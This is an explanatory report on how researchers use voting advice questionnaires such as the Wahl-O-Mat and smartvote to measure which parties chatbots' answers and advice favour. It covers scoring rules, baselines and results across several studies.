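# Language models as voting advisers: which parties they favour, and whether their advice follows their own stated positions

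## How does a voting advice questionnaire work, and how is a chatbot tested with one?

A voting advice application (VAA) is an online questionnaire that ranks parties or candidates by how closely their positions on policy statements match a voter's answers. Millions of Europeans fill one in before an election. Since ChatGPT and similar chatbots came into everyday use, some voters have begun describing their views to a chatbot instead and asking whom to vote for. A chatbot has no published table of party positions and no fixed formula, so nobody can work out from its design which parties its advice favours. Researchers have to test the advice it gives, and many use the statements, party positions and scoring rule of an existing VAA.

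Researchers look for partisan skew, meaning that a model systematically recommends particular parties too often or too rarely. A model could favour the left or the right, but it could also favour the largest parties or those that newspapers write about most. Researchers can also check whether the advice is skewed in the same way as the model's own answers to political questions.

### The tools and their users

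*Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026) traces the tools back to the 1980s and cites a September 2025 census that found them in more than 80 countries. Studies of chatbots use a few of them repeatedly. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat belongs to the Federal Agency for Civic Education (Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, bpb), a government body. The two large Dutch tools are StemWijzer, which the civic education institute ProDemos runs, and Kieskompas, which grew out of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. The organisation Politools runs smartvote in Switzerland. EU and I, a project of the European University Institute in Florence, covers European Parliament elections across the member states. In Denmark, media companies publish "candidate tests", which match voters with individual politicians.

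These tools get their party positions in different ways. For the Wahl-O-Mat, the parties answer 80 to 100 draft statements, political scientists check the answers, and 38 statements are kept, according to *In use millions of times*, an account by 3pc, the agency that designs the site. The editors want statements that tell the parties apart, so a demand on which all parties agree is unlikely to be kept. Smartvote questions each candidate, and candidates must answer every question to appear in the results. Other tools combine coding by researchers with answers from the parties. Vox Pop Labs' *Methodenbericht Wahl Navi* describes a German tool whose makers derive positions from politicians' public statements and also ask the parties directly. Kieskompas and EU and I use a similar combination. Parties that place themselves can make their programme look slightly more attractive, while coding depends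 on the researchers' judgement.

Operators often publish the number of times their questionnaires are used. StemWijzer grew from 6,500 uses in 1998 to over 9 million in 2023, and bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 übertrifft bisherigen Nutzungsrekord deutlich* (2025) reports 26 million uses for that year's German election, up from 21.3 million in 2021. These counts can exceed the number of users because one person can fill in the questionnaire several times. *How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications?* (Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, 2026) instead uses national election studies, which ask a sample of the electorate whether they used a VAA. Across 48 elections in 15 countries, use rose almost everywhere. In the most recent elections, it ranged from 20% in Switzerland to 68% in Finland, both in 2023. Users are still younger, better educated, more interested in politics and further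 to the left than the population, so they are not a representative sample of the electorate.

It is harder to determine how many people ask chatbots, because each survey team asked something different. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) is based on a survey of 5,273 US adults in mid-October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. It found that 8% were using chatbots for election information. Of those, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

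The British figures are higher but need more careful interpretation. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the July 2024 general election. In that survey, 9% named chatbots among their sources of political information over the previous four weeks, compared with 54% for television. Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen (2026), in *How AI is shaping elections*, put the chatbot figure at 20.3% among 2,137 adults in 2026. They suggest that use may have more than doubled, though they note that the two samples differ. Only 4.5% of their respondents had used AI to help decide how to vote, while 14.1% were open to doing so. Another figure of "one in five" comes from *AI, elections and online misinformation* (2026), an Opinium poll of 2,005 adults for the think tank Demos, conducted around the May local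 elections. According to Local Government Lawyer (2026), that figure includes AI search as well as chatbots.

University of Strathclyde researchers surveyed voters in Scotland in the week before the parliamentary election of 7 May 2026. Election Analysis' *From chatbots to the ballotbox* reports that 71% had never used chatbots to learn about the election. University of Strathclyde's *More than one in 10 voters under 25 used AI* reports that 7% had used one to help decide their vote, including 13% of those aged 16 to 24. The best-known Dutch figure measures intended rather than actual use. In AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025), a tenth of the 1,220 respondents thought it likely that they would ask a chatbot about candidates, parties or election issues, as did 17.2% of those under 35. The article's figure of "1.8 million citizens" comes from applying the overall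 share to the population, not from counting actual conversations.

Between 3% and 7% of adults in these surveys wanted or had used a chatbot's help with the vote itself. That is far below the figures for VAAs, but the comparison is loose because neither Britain nor the United States is among the 15 countries with VAA data.

### How the Wahl-O-Mat computes a match

A Wahl-O-Mat user answers each statement with "agree", "neutral" or "disagree", or skips it. bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022), the agency's calculation sheet, explains the scoring. A party earns 2 points for giving the same answer as the user, 1 point if only one of them answered "neutral", and 0 for the opposite answer. Points are doubled for statements the user marks as important, and a skipped statement does not count. The match score is the party's total points divided by the maximum it could have earned.

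In symbols, let disagree, neutral and agree be 0, 1 and 2. Write *u* for the user's answer to a statement, *p* for the party's, and *w* for the weight, which is 1 or 2. Then

match score = Σ *w*(2 − |*u* − *p*|) / Σ 2*w*,

summed over all statements that the user did not skip.

Take an invented questionnaire with five statements and a voter who marks the fourth as important.

| Statement | Voter | Party A | Points A | Party B | Points B | Maximum |
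|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agree | agree | 2 | agree | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | disagree | agree | 0 | disagree | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | neutral | agree | 1 | disagree | 1 | 2 |
| 4 (important) | agree | agree | 4 | disagree | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | disagree | neutral | 1 | disagree | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | 8 | | 7 | 12 |

Party A scores 8/12, or 67%, and Party B 7/12, or 58%. Without the double weight, A would have 6 out of 10 and B 7, so marking one statement "important" changes the winner. If the voter keeps that weight but skips statement 2, the maximum falls to 10, and A scores 80% and B 50%.

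The agency's example works the same way with 38 statements. Its fictitious user skips two and gives double weight to seven, for a maximum of 86 points. The four parties score 33.7%, 57.0%, 62.8% and 39.5%, so a winning match of 63% is not odd.

Smartvote uses the same idea with finer steps. According to its *Methodenbeschreibung* (2026), a standard question allows "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no", coded 100, 75, 25 and 0, and the program adds up the absolute differences between the voter's and the candidate's answers. In its example, a voter says "yes" four times and the candidate gives each of the four answers once. The differences of 0, 25, 75 and 100 sum to 200 out of a possible 400, so the match is 50%. Voters can weight a question by 2, 1 or 0.5. Mathematicians call this sum the city-block distance, and the Wahl-O-Mat uses the same distance on a three-point scale. Both are proximity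 models, which recommend the party whose positions lie closest to the voter's, usually with more weight on issues the voter finds important.

### What a match score means without a baseline

If a chatbot fills in the Wahl-O-Mat and gets a 60% match with a party, this suggests mild sympathy for that party only if a respondent with no political views would have scored lower. Anyone can calculate that respondent's score from the matching rule.

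A respondent who answers "neutral" to every statement scores exactly 50% against a party that never answers neutral, because each statement yields 1 point out of 2. If the party is neutral on a share *n* of the statements, the respondent gets full points on those, and the score rises to (1 + *n*)/2.

A respondent who picks one of the three answers at random scores an average of (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1 point out of 2, or 50%, on a statement where the party has taken a side. Where the party is neutral, the average is (1 + 2 + 1)/3 = 4/3 points, or two thirds of the maximum. The average score over the whole questionnaire is therefore 1/2 + *n*/6, where *n* is the share of statements on which the party is neutral. Single runs vary around this average. With 38 statements and a party without neutral answers, the standard deviation is about 6.6 percentage points, so 19 random runs out of 20 fall between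 roughly 37% and 63%.

A respondent who agrees with every statement earns 2 points wherever the party agrees and 1 where it is neutral. The score is therefore the party's share of "agree" answers plus half its share of neutral ones. A chatbot that tends to agree with any statement will look close to the parties that agree often.

The parties in the agency's calculation sheet show how large these effects are. Party 1 agrees with 12 statements, is neutral on 10 and disagrees with 16. Party 2 agrees with 19, is neutral on 6 and disagrees with 13. On the unweighted questionnaire the three mindless respondents would score as follows.

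| Respondent | Party 1 | Party 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 63% | 58% |
| Random (expected) | 54% | 53% |
| Always agrees | 45% | 58% |

A chatbot that avoids taking a position by answering "neutral" to every statement would appear to prefer Party 1, and one that agrees with every statement would appear to prefer Party 2 by 13 points, though neither has expressed a political preference. A match score therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores these uniform answers produce for the same party on the same questionnaire.

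Another problem is that parties with similar answers necessarily get similar scores. If two parties give opposite answers on four of 38 statements and the same answer on the rest, their match with each other is 68 out of 76 points, or 89%. Only those four statements can separate a respondent's scores with the two parties, so the scores of any person or chatbot can differ by at most 10.5 percentage points. Someone who matches the first party at 80% must match the second at 69% or more. In general, the gap between a respondent's scores with two parties is at most 100% minus the parties' match with each other. High scores with three similar parties are therefore largely a single finding, and the order of the three may depend on only two or three statements. When two parties disagree on everything, a respondent's scores with them always add up to 100%, so a low score with one means a high score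 with the other.

### VAAs are not a neutral yardstick

Garzia and colleagues list four points at which the makers of a VAA affect its advice: which statements they choose and how they word them, how they place the parties, which formula they use, and how they display the result. People who study VAAs therefore don't treat the result as the correct answer, or different advice from a chatbot as an error.

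The scoring formula alone can decide which party matches a voter best. Suppose a voter agrees with four statements, Party C is neutral on all four, and Party D agrees with two and disagrees with two. Under the Wahl-O-Mat rule, both parties score 50%. If the makers counted only identical answers, D would win with two matches to C's none. If they squared the distances between answers to give large disagreements more weight, C's four one-point gaps would add up to 4 and D's two two-point gaps to 8, so C would win. Choosing a formula therefore involves a political judgement about whether being neutral on everything is better than agreeing on half the statements and disagreeing on the other half.

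The most detailed look inside a working tool comes from Denmark. Astante, Sinatra and Sekara (2026), in *It Takes So Little to Change So Much*, obtained the algorithm of the Kandidattest, the candidate test of the newspaper *Politiken*, through a freedom of information request. Journalists select 20 questions from a larger pool on which the parties have given feedback. Voters and candidates answer on a scale from 1 to 5, so that their answers can lie 0 to 4 steps apart, and voters mark each question as important, neutral or not important. Each distance costs the candidate penalty points, which start at a fixed amount and rise evenly with every step:

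| Voter's marking | Penalty for identical answers | Added for each step apart | Penalty for opposite answers (4 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not important | 12 | 3 | 24 |
| Neutral | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| Important | 0 | 9 | 36 |

The program adds up the penalties over the 20 questions, divides the total by 720 (20 times the highest penalty of 36), expresses the result as a percentage, rounds it up and subtracts it from 100.

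A candidate collects penalty points even for giving exactly the voter's own answer, unless the voter has marked the question as important. If a voter leaves every question at "neutral", a candidate with 20 identical answers gets a penalty of 120 out of 720, and the site reports a match of 83%. If the same voter marks every question as not important, the reported match falls to 66%. Voters therefore can't compare a percentage from one VAA with a percentage from another. The ranking isn't affected, because every candidate gets the same extra points for a given voter. It depends on the points added for each step between the voter's answer and the candidate's, which are 3, 6 or 9 depending on the importance marked. The three markings are therefore weighted 1 to 2 to 3. Smartvote's are weighted 1 to 2 to 4, and the Wahl-O-Mat doesn't let voters mark a statement as less important.

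To test how stable the recommendations are, Astante and colleagues invented 100,000 users who answered and weighted the questions at random, then changed one penalty at a time and counted how often the top result changed. Adding one point to a penalty for identical answers changed the top candidate or candidates for 23% to 27% of users, depending on the marking. The new top candidate often came from the same party, so the top party changed in only about 8% to 10% of cases. In the version for Copenhagen's 2025 municipal election, which was answered by 16 parties rather than 779 candidates, adding one point changed the top party for 16% to 18% of users.

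These figures probably overstate what a real voter would experience. People who answer at random are about equally far from many candidates, so near-ties are common among them. Astante and colleagues also count it as a change when one of two tied candidates drops by a single percentage point, and ties are common with 779 candidates scored in whole percentages. Even so, a single penalty point is an arbitrary amount, and the documentation gives no reason for the weights, which could affect many voters. In a survey that Astante and colleagues cite, 62% of eligible Danish voters had used a VAA in the month before the 2022 election, and 45% reported that they had followed its advice.

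A chatbot that names the party a voting advice application ranks second, two points behind the first, has not made a meaningful mistake. Many such deviations towards the same party are better evidence that the chatbot favours it.

### Four ways to test a chatbot

Researchers have used the questionnaires in four kinds of test, and reports in the press often run them together.

In an own-answer test, the model fills in the questionnaire itself, and the researchers match its answers to the parties' positions. The result describes the political content of what the model writes when someone asks for its position. The test takes few resources to run, and anyone can repeat it. It has all the baseline problems described above, and they get worse if the model refuses some statements or changes its answer when the wording changes. The test also doesn't involve a voter, so it doesn't show which party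 the model would recommend to one. A model might agree with every demand of one party and still recommend a different, conservative party to a conservative pensioner.

That case needs a voter-profile test, in which researchers give the model a voter's views and ask which party this voter should choose. The views may come from a real survey respondent, or the researchers may copy a party's own answers and check whether the model recommends that party. The Dutch Data Protection Authority also compared chatbots with established VAAs, and Euronews (2025) reported its warning against using chatbots as voting aids. A voter-profile test comes closest to what voters do, but its results can't be interpreted without a benchmark. If half of the profiles are left-wing, half of the recommendations should be too. A useful measure is the excess recommendation, which is the share of recommendations a party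 receives minus the share that a stated benchmark would give it for the same voters. If a model recommends a party to 30% of the profiles and the VAA would do so for 20%, the excess is 10 points. The benchmark can be a VAA's result, which is itself partly arbitrary, or the party that the respondents actually support, and the two can give different answers.

Real conversations are also messier than the test. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) opens with Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who spent hours one evening going through his ballot race by race with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican but not for candidates of the "Make America Great Again" movement, and he brought up immigration halfway through. The chatbot said that it shouldn't tell him how to vote and offered to compare the candidates by his own criteria. A prompt that lists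 38 answers and asks for the name of one party captures little of this, least of all how a chatbot can influence a voter by choosing which facts about a candidate to mention.

In a party-rating test, researchers ask the model to score or choose parties or candidates, again without telling it anything about a voter. This shows which parties the model favours by default, and perhaps what an undecided person would hear if they simply asked "who is best?" It can't show whether the model would still favour those parties once it knew what the voter wanted.

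The party-knowledge test checks whether a model knows where the parties stand. Researchers ask it what position a named party takes on an issue and compare the answer with the position coded by the party itself or by experts. Here too, the score must be compared with guessing, since a model that always answers "agrees" is right whenever the party agrees. Frequent errors can skew the advice towards some parties even if the model has no political preference. For instance, a model that knows the big parties' programmes but has only a vague idea of the small parties' may never name a small party as anyone's best match. But a model that knows every position can still weigh them in a way that favours one side, so a good result on this test does not show that the advice is unbiased.

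## Which parties do chatbots match when they answer the questionnaire themselves?

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers began testing which parties a chatbot matches when it answers the questionnaire itself. In nearly all the tests on German and Dutch elections, the chatbot's answers matched left-wing parties best and far-right parties worst. The size of the gap depends heavily on the scoring rule, the prompt and the number of "neutral" answers. The best-matching party also depends on which parties the researchers include.

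### The first tests, 2022 to 2024

In December 2022, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte gave ChatGPT the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements from Germany's 2021 federal election (*The political ideology of conversational AI*, 2023). They entered the statements by hand, in the order a human user would see them, and told the chatbot to reply only "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". It agreed with 20 statements, disagreed with 5 and was neutral on 13. Its match score was highest with the Greens (72%) and lowest with the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD, 38%).

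Hartmann and colleagues published every answer, so anyone can calculate what a respondent without opinions would have scored. The third column below is for a respondent who agrees with every statement. The fourth keeps ChatGPT's 20 "agree", 5 "disagree" and 13 "neutral" answers but assigns them to the statements at random. Comparing ChatGPT's actual scores with the fourth column removes any effect of its general tendency to agree or stay neutral.

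| Party | ChatGPT | Always agrees | ChatGPT's answers shuffled (average) | ChatGPT minus shuffled, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left (socialist) | 67% | 53% | 52% | +15 |
| SPD (Social Democrats) | 64% | 66% | 56% | +8 |
| Greens | 72% | 63% | 56% | +16 |
| FDP (liberals) | 55% | 57% | 57% | −1 |
| CDU/CSU (conservatives) | 55% | 49% | 54% | +2 |
| AfD (far right) | 38% | 50% | 51% | −13 |

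The score from a single shuffle typically differs from the average by 5 to 6 points, so ChatGPT's high match with the Greens and The Left and its low match with the AfD are too far from the average to attribute to chance. The SPD result is much weaker. The SPD agreed with 25 of the 38 statements, so a respondent who agreed with everything would have matched it better than ChatGPT did. ChatGPT matched the FDP and the CDU/CSU about as well as its shuffled answers would.

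ChatGPT also contradicted the Greens outright on four statements. It opposed a general speed limit on motorways, and it supported abolishing the solidarity surcharge (a supplement to income tax), granting asylum only to the politically persecuted, and letting companies decide whether staff may work from home.

Hartmann and colleagues then ran the questionnaire five more times: once unchanged, once in reverse order, once with polite phrases added, once with every statement negated and once in Spanish. The Greens came first or joint first each time, with scores between 66% and 79%, while the AfD's ranged from 32% to 45%. The Greens' lowest score came from the unchanged repeat, which moved their score by almost 7 points, as much as any of the rewordings did. One run per wording therefore isn't enough to separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between runs.

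One of their comparisons makes the lean look larger than it is. To compare ChatGPT with the electorate, they divided each party's match score by the sum of all six scores and treated the result as a vote share. On this measure The Left gets 19%, which is 13.7 points more than its share of the votes for those six parties. But a respondent who matched all six parties equally would give each of them 16.7%, which is already 11.4 points above The Left's actual share. Most of the reported excess therefore comes from the conversion.

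For the Netherlands, the same researchers used the 30 StemWijzer statements from the 2021 election. GroenLinks, the green party, scored 47%, and the Socialist Party and the Labour Party scored 40% each, a gap of about two answers.

Leiden University's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias in Stemwijzer voting advice application* describes a similar test from early 2023. Merel van den Broek, a master's student in linguistics, gave ChatGPT the same 2021 questionnaire for a course assignment, because its training texts ended that year. ChatGPT matched best with the SP, Denk (a party with many supporters from migrant families) and D66 (progressive liberals), and worst with JA21, BBB and FVD, all on the right. The university published no match scores, and Stephan Raaijmakers, who taught on the course, called the test "only a small experiment".

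The same chatbot therefore matched different parties most closely in two tests that used the same questionnaire. One reason is that Hartmann and colleagues included only parties with at least 5% of the vote, which excluded Denk.

Data journalists at the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* repeated the exercise for the state elections in Thuringia and Saxony on 1 September 2024. According to Brussels Signal's *German State elections experiment suggests AI has leftist bias*, they put each Wahl-O-Mat question to ChatGPT 100 times. In Thuringia its answers were closest to the SPD, The Left, the Greens and the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance, which combines left-wing economic policy with a restrictive line on migration. In Saxony the Pirate Party came first, followed by The Left and V-Partei³, a small vegan party. The AfD came last in both states, though only slightly below the CDU and the FDP.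 Brussels Signal gives no match scores, so the size of these gaps is unclear. Asking each question 100 times largely removes the effect of random variation in ChatGPT's answers, but it can't correct for a prompt or questionnaire that biases them.

ChatGPT's closest matches were sometimes centrist rather than left-wing. In *smartvote*'s 30-question version for the 2023 Swiss election, seven of the twelve closest candidates belonged to the Green Liberals or their youth wing, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024).

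### The 2025 Bundestag election

Two research teams tested models with the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for the federal election of February 2025, both in German and in English translation. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models, which anyone can download, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The prompt described the model as an honest bot that evaluates political statements "with your opinion" and allowed the answers "yes", "neutral" and "no". The scoring followed the Wahl-O-Mat rule without double weights.

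In *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Kurtulus and Kruspe (2025) tested three commercial models: OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, xAI's grok-3-mini and DeepSeek's deepseek-chat. They asked for "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" and repeated every question 100 times, because such services can give different answers even with randomness set to zero. They counted only identical answers as matches and treated refusals as mismatches.

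That difference in scoring changes the match percentages a lot. ChatGPT's 2022 answers match the Greens' at 72% under the Wahl-O-Mat rule, but at only 55% when only identical answers count. The match with the AfD falls from 38% to 21%. Picking one of the three answers at random would score about 50% under the first rule and 33% under the second.

The table gives the score in German first and the score in English second, in percent. A dash means that no figure is available.

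| Model | Random answers | The Left | Greens | SPD | FDP | CDU/CSU | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 50 | 78 / 79 | 74 / 70 | 66 / 70 | 41 / 39 | 39 / 38 | 26 / 25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50 | 72 / 75 | 71 / 76 | 71 / 74 | 49 / 43 | 47 / 39 | 34 / 29 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 50 | 71 / 66 | 72 / 70 | 70 / 70 | 45 / 53 | 46 / 51 | 38 / 41 |
| s1 32B | 50 | 64 / 66 | 68 / 72 | 66 / 64 | 54 / 53 | 47 / 46 | 37 / 28 |
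| Llama 3 8B | 50 | 68 / 63 | 67 / 62 | 70 / 62 | 53 / 47 | 51 / 43 | 38 / 38 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 59 / 57 | 58 / 55 | 63 / 58 | 51 / 51 | 53 / 53 | 50 / 53 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50 | 63 / 66 | 59 / 59 | 62 / 59 | 47 / 42 | 46 / 33 | 49 / 41 |
| *Average of these seven* | 50 | 68 / 67 | 67 / 66 | 67 / 65 | 48 / 47 | 47 / 43 | 39 / 36 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (identical answers only) | 33 | 66 / 58 | 84 / 58 | 76 / 55 | 45 / 34 | 45 / 26 | 26 / 11 |
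| deepseek-chat (identical answers only) | 33 | 61 / 37 | 63 / 39 | 71 / 42 | 29 / 26 | 50 / 24 | 26 / 11 |
| grok-3-mini (identical answers only) | 33 | – / – | – / 66 | – / 63 | – / – | – / 37 | – / 11 |

Three of the entries shown as 66 appear as 62.79 in Exler and colleagues' published table. This report uses 65.79, rounded to 66, because no set of 38 answers can produce 62.79 and 65.79 agrees with the averages in their text.

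When they answer in German, the seven open models match The Left, the Greens and the SPD 17 or 18 points better than random answers would. They match the CDU/CSU and the FDP slightly worse than chance, and the AfD 11 points worse. The order of the three left-of-centre parties means little, because those parties often give the same answers. Among the parties in the table, The Left comes first for three models, the SPD for two and the Greens for two.

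The best-matching party changes again when more parties are compared. Exler and colleagues included twelve, and the highest average scores went to the satirical Die PARTEI in German (71%) and the animal-rights party Tierschutzpartei in English (73%), neither of which has seats in the Bundestag. Llama 3 70B matched Die PARTEI at 87% in English. Claims about which party a chatbot "would vote for" therefore depend on how many small parties the researchers included.

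In English, all three commercial models gave the same answer as the AfD on only 4 of the 38 statements. The evidence for agreement with left-leaning parties is less consistent. DeepSeek's highest score in English, 42% agreement with the SPD, is 9 points above the score for random answers, which varies by about 8 points from run to run. ChatGPT's 84% agreement with the Greens in German is far outside that range. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) found more than 75% agreement with left-wing parties on the same questionnaire.

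Newer models soon replaced all of these, and gpt-3.5-turbo was already dated in 2025, but the pattern has appeared in newer models too. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave the *smartvote* questionnaire to 66 models released up to early 2026 and again found that their agreement with parties generally fell from left to right.

### Neutral answers, forced answers and translation

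Under the Wahl-O-Mat rule, neutral answers pull a model's scores towards 50%. In ChatGPT's 2022 test, 13 of its 38 answers were neutral. Counting only the other 25 raises its match with the Greens from 72% to 82% and lowers its match with the AfD from 38% to 30%, which widens the gap between the two parties from 34 to 52 points.

Mistral 7B is the extreme case, as it answered "neutral" to all but three of the English statements. Its English scores for these six parties, 51% to 58%, are therefore almost exactly those of a respondent who never takes a position. They make it look like the most balanced model in the table, but they provide almost no evidence of its lean.

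Exler and colleagues also counted an average of about seven more neutral answers per model in German than in English. The model s1 gave 21 neutral answers in German and none in English. From German to English, its match with the AfD fell from 37% to 28% and its match with the Greens rose from 68% to 72%. The counts need some caution, because they don't all fit the paper's table of matches. Llama 3 70B is reported to have given more than 20 neutral answers in German. Even 21 would guarantee a match of at least 27.6% with any party, but the table gives the model 26.3% with the AfD.

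They conclude that translation into English strengthens the left-wing bias. They measure this bias by allocating parliamentary seats in proportion to each model's match scores and calculating how far the average seat lies to the left of the centre. This deviation rose from 13.5% in German to 15.0% in English. The average match with The Left, the Greens and the SPD fell slightly in English, but the deviation still rose because the match with the CDU/CSU and the AfD fell further. DeepSeek R1, by contrast, was closer to the centre in English. The English prompt also included an instruction never to explain the answers, which is missing from the German version printed in the appendix.

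Kurtulus and Kruspe found a different language effect. Switching from English to German raised the scores of all six parties, for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. ChatGPT gave about ten more answers identical to the Greens' and six more identical to the AfD's. Kurtulus and Kruspe suggest that German wording moves the models closer to the positions of mainstream parties, but a change of opinion is unlikely to move a model towards the Greens and the AfD at once. Their scoring rule offers a simpler explanation. It counts a neutral answer as a mismatch with every party that takes a side, so a model that gives fewer neutral answers gains matches with all the parties. If half of a model's answers are neutral and the rest are split randomly between agreeing and disagreeing, it will match about 25% of the answers of a party that always takes a side. With no neutral answers, it will match about 50%.

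Another difficulty is that almost all these tests forbid the model to explain itself. Voters who type a question normally set no such limit, so they may never see the answer a model gives when it isn't allowed to hedge. Even under this instruction, ChatGPT's replies to Hartmann and colleagues averaged 81 words. Grok mostly failed to answer questions about the reference to God in the constitution, work permits for asylum seekers and the right to strike. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 84% of the *smartvote* questions, so Barmettler left it out.

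In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) catalogued how earlier researchers had asked their questions. They list both Hartmann and colleagues and van den Broek as using forced choices. Hartmann's team tried each variation of the prompt once, and van den Broek did not vary the prompt.

### Are the answers stable, and do larger models lean further left?

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) tested whether models answer consistently when a statement is reworded, in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*. They collected 239 statements from voting advice applications (VAAs) in seven European countries and prepared several versions of each: three paraphrases, a negation with "not", and a reversal made by changing a key word. They gave English versions to six models with six different instructions and drew 30 responses to each prompt. The models had no neutral option.

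An answer counted as reliable only if it stayed the same when the researchers paraphrased the statement or swapped the order of the answer options, and flipped when they negated or reversed the statement. One side also had to clearly outnumber the other among the 30 responses.

The best model usually gave the same answer when a demand was paraphrased. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative when answers tend to flip. Llama 2 70B reached 0.89 on paraphrases, and a group of six students reached 0.90. Both were much less consistent when a demand was negated, where a consistent respondent should come close to −1. The students reached −0.69, Llama 2 70B only −0.36, and the two smallest models about −0.1. Small models often agreed with both a demand and its opposite.

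This is another way to understand the main claim of Exler and colleagues, that larger models lean further left. On their seat measure, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters deviate to the left by 9% on average, those with 32 billion by 14% and those with 70 billion by 22%. Three of the same researchers had already reported a link between size and political leaning for the 2024 European Parliament election.

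Seven models from different developers are weak evidence for such a trend, but the Llama models allow two comparisons within one product family. The gap between the German match scores of The Left and the AfD grows from 14 points for the small Llama 2 to 38 for the large one, and from 30 points for the small Llama 3 to 51 for the large one.

A small model may have the same lean as a large one but express it less consistently. Ceron and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B gave the same response under all six instructions for 75% of the statements, and Llama 2 7B for only 36%. Random answers pull every match score towards 50%. If a model gave Llama 2 70B's German answers to half of the 2025 statements and random answers to the other half, its match with The Left would fall from 72% to 61%, and its match with the AfD would rise from 34% to 42%. Llama 2 7B scored 63% with The Left and 49% with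 the AfD. Much of the size effect could therefore come from a difference in consistency, and a single run per statement isn't enough to distinguish a weaker lean from a less consistent one.

Later research is also less clear about whether a model's size affects its political position. Barmettler cites a 2026 comparison by Peng and colleagues in which size did not predict position. He also cites work by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in results and the phrasing under 2%. If that holds more widely, wording matters less when comparing models than when making a claim about any one statement.

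### The lean differs between policy areas

Ceron and colleagues also checked whether the questionnaires themselves might produce the leftward lean. In these, left-wing and centre parties tended to agree with the statements, while right-wing parties tended to disagree. Most models agreed more often than they disagreed, so they would have looked left-wing even if their answers had no political content.

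The researchers therefore analysed agreement and disagreement separately. When the models rejected a statement, they still sided more often with left-wing parties, although right-wing parties reject statements more often. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 10% for left-wing parties, 5% for centre parties and 2.5% for right-wing parties. This is better evidence of a left-wing lean than a raw match score, because a tendency to agree with statements can't explain it.

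The lean varied by subject. The researchers assigned the statements to eight policy areas and, using only reliable answers, scored each model from −1 (opposes the policy) to +1 (supports it). The medium-sized and large models favoured more environmental protection, a larger welfare state and a liberal society, which fits left-wing programmes. But the two larger versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also favoured law and order, and support for liberal economic policy and tight public finances was moderate. On migration, the models generally took no clear side.

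ChatGPT's 2022 answers on migration were mixed in the same way. It opposed ending family reunification for recognised refugees but agreed that only the politically persecuted should receive asylum.

A score near zero can mean either that a model supports half of the demands in an area or that it gave too few reliable answers there. Even so, the result matters for every match score in this section. A Wahl-O-Mat with many statements on climate and welfare will place such a model further left than one with many on policing and public debt, so part of the difference between match scores in two elections may reflect what the editors chose to ask.

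Ceron and colleagues tested only English translations, and all their models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores by policy area may not apply to current chatbots.

### Voting for one of two named candidates

A party-rating test uses no policy statements. In *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections*, Ricciuti (2025) told four models they were invited to vote "in a virtual world" and had to choose between two named politicians, one from the left and one from the right. He ran this 100 times for each of ten countries, swapping the order of the names in half of the runs. The table gives votes for the left candidate, then the right, with refusals in brackets.

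| Country | Left candidate | Right candidate | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Large | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Olaf Scholz | Friedrich Merz | 86–0 (14) | 96–3 (1) | 94–6 | 98–2 |
| France | Jean-Luc Mélenchon | Marine Le Pen | 21–0 (79) | 6–0 (94) | 93–7 | 100–0 |
| Italy | Elly Schlein | Giorgia Meloni | 71–0 (29) | 21–70 (9) | 49–51 | 72–28 |
| Spain | Pedro Sánchez | Santiago Abascal | 49–0 (51) | 99–0 (1) | 99–1 | 99–1 |
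| Poland | Włodzimierz Czarzasty | Jarosław Kaczyński | 7–0 (93) | 57–2 (41) | 47–53 | 74–26 |
| Romania | Marcel Ciolacu | Florin Cîțu | 62–0 (38) | 100–0 | 62–38 | 100–0 |
| Netherlands | Jesse Klaver | Geert Wilders | 61–0 (39) | 95–0 (5) | 68–32 | 51–49 |
| Belgium | Paul Magnette | Bart De Wever | 77–4 (19) | 91–9 | 51–49 | 79–21 |
| Czechia | Jan Hamáček | Tomio Okamura | 24–7 (69) | 79–2 (19) | 62–38 | 50–50 |
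| Sweden | Magdalena Andersson | Jimmie Åkesson | 41–0 (59) | 90–0 (10) | 82–18 | 99–1 |

The left candidate won clearly in 27 of the 40 combinations of model and country. The right candidate won clearly in one, Claude's vote for Meloni. The rest were ties or mostly refusals. (Ricciuti lists GPT-4o's Polish result as a win for the left, but the model refused 93 times out of 100.)

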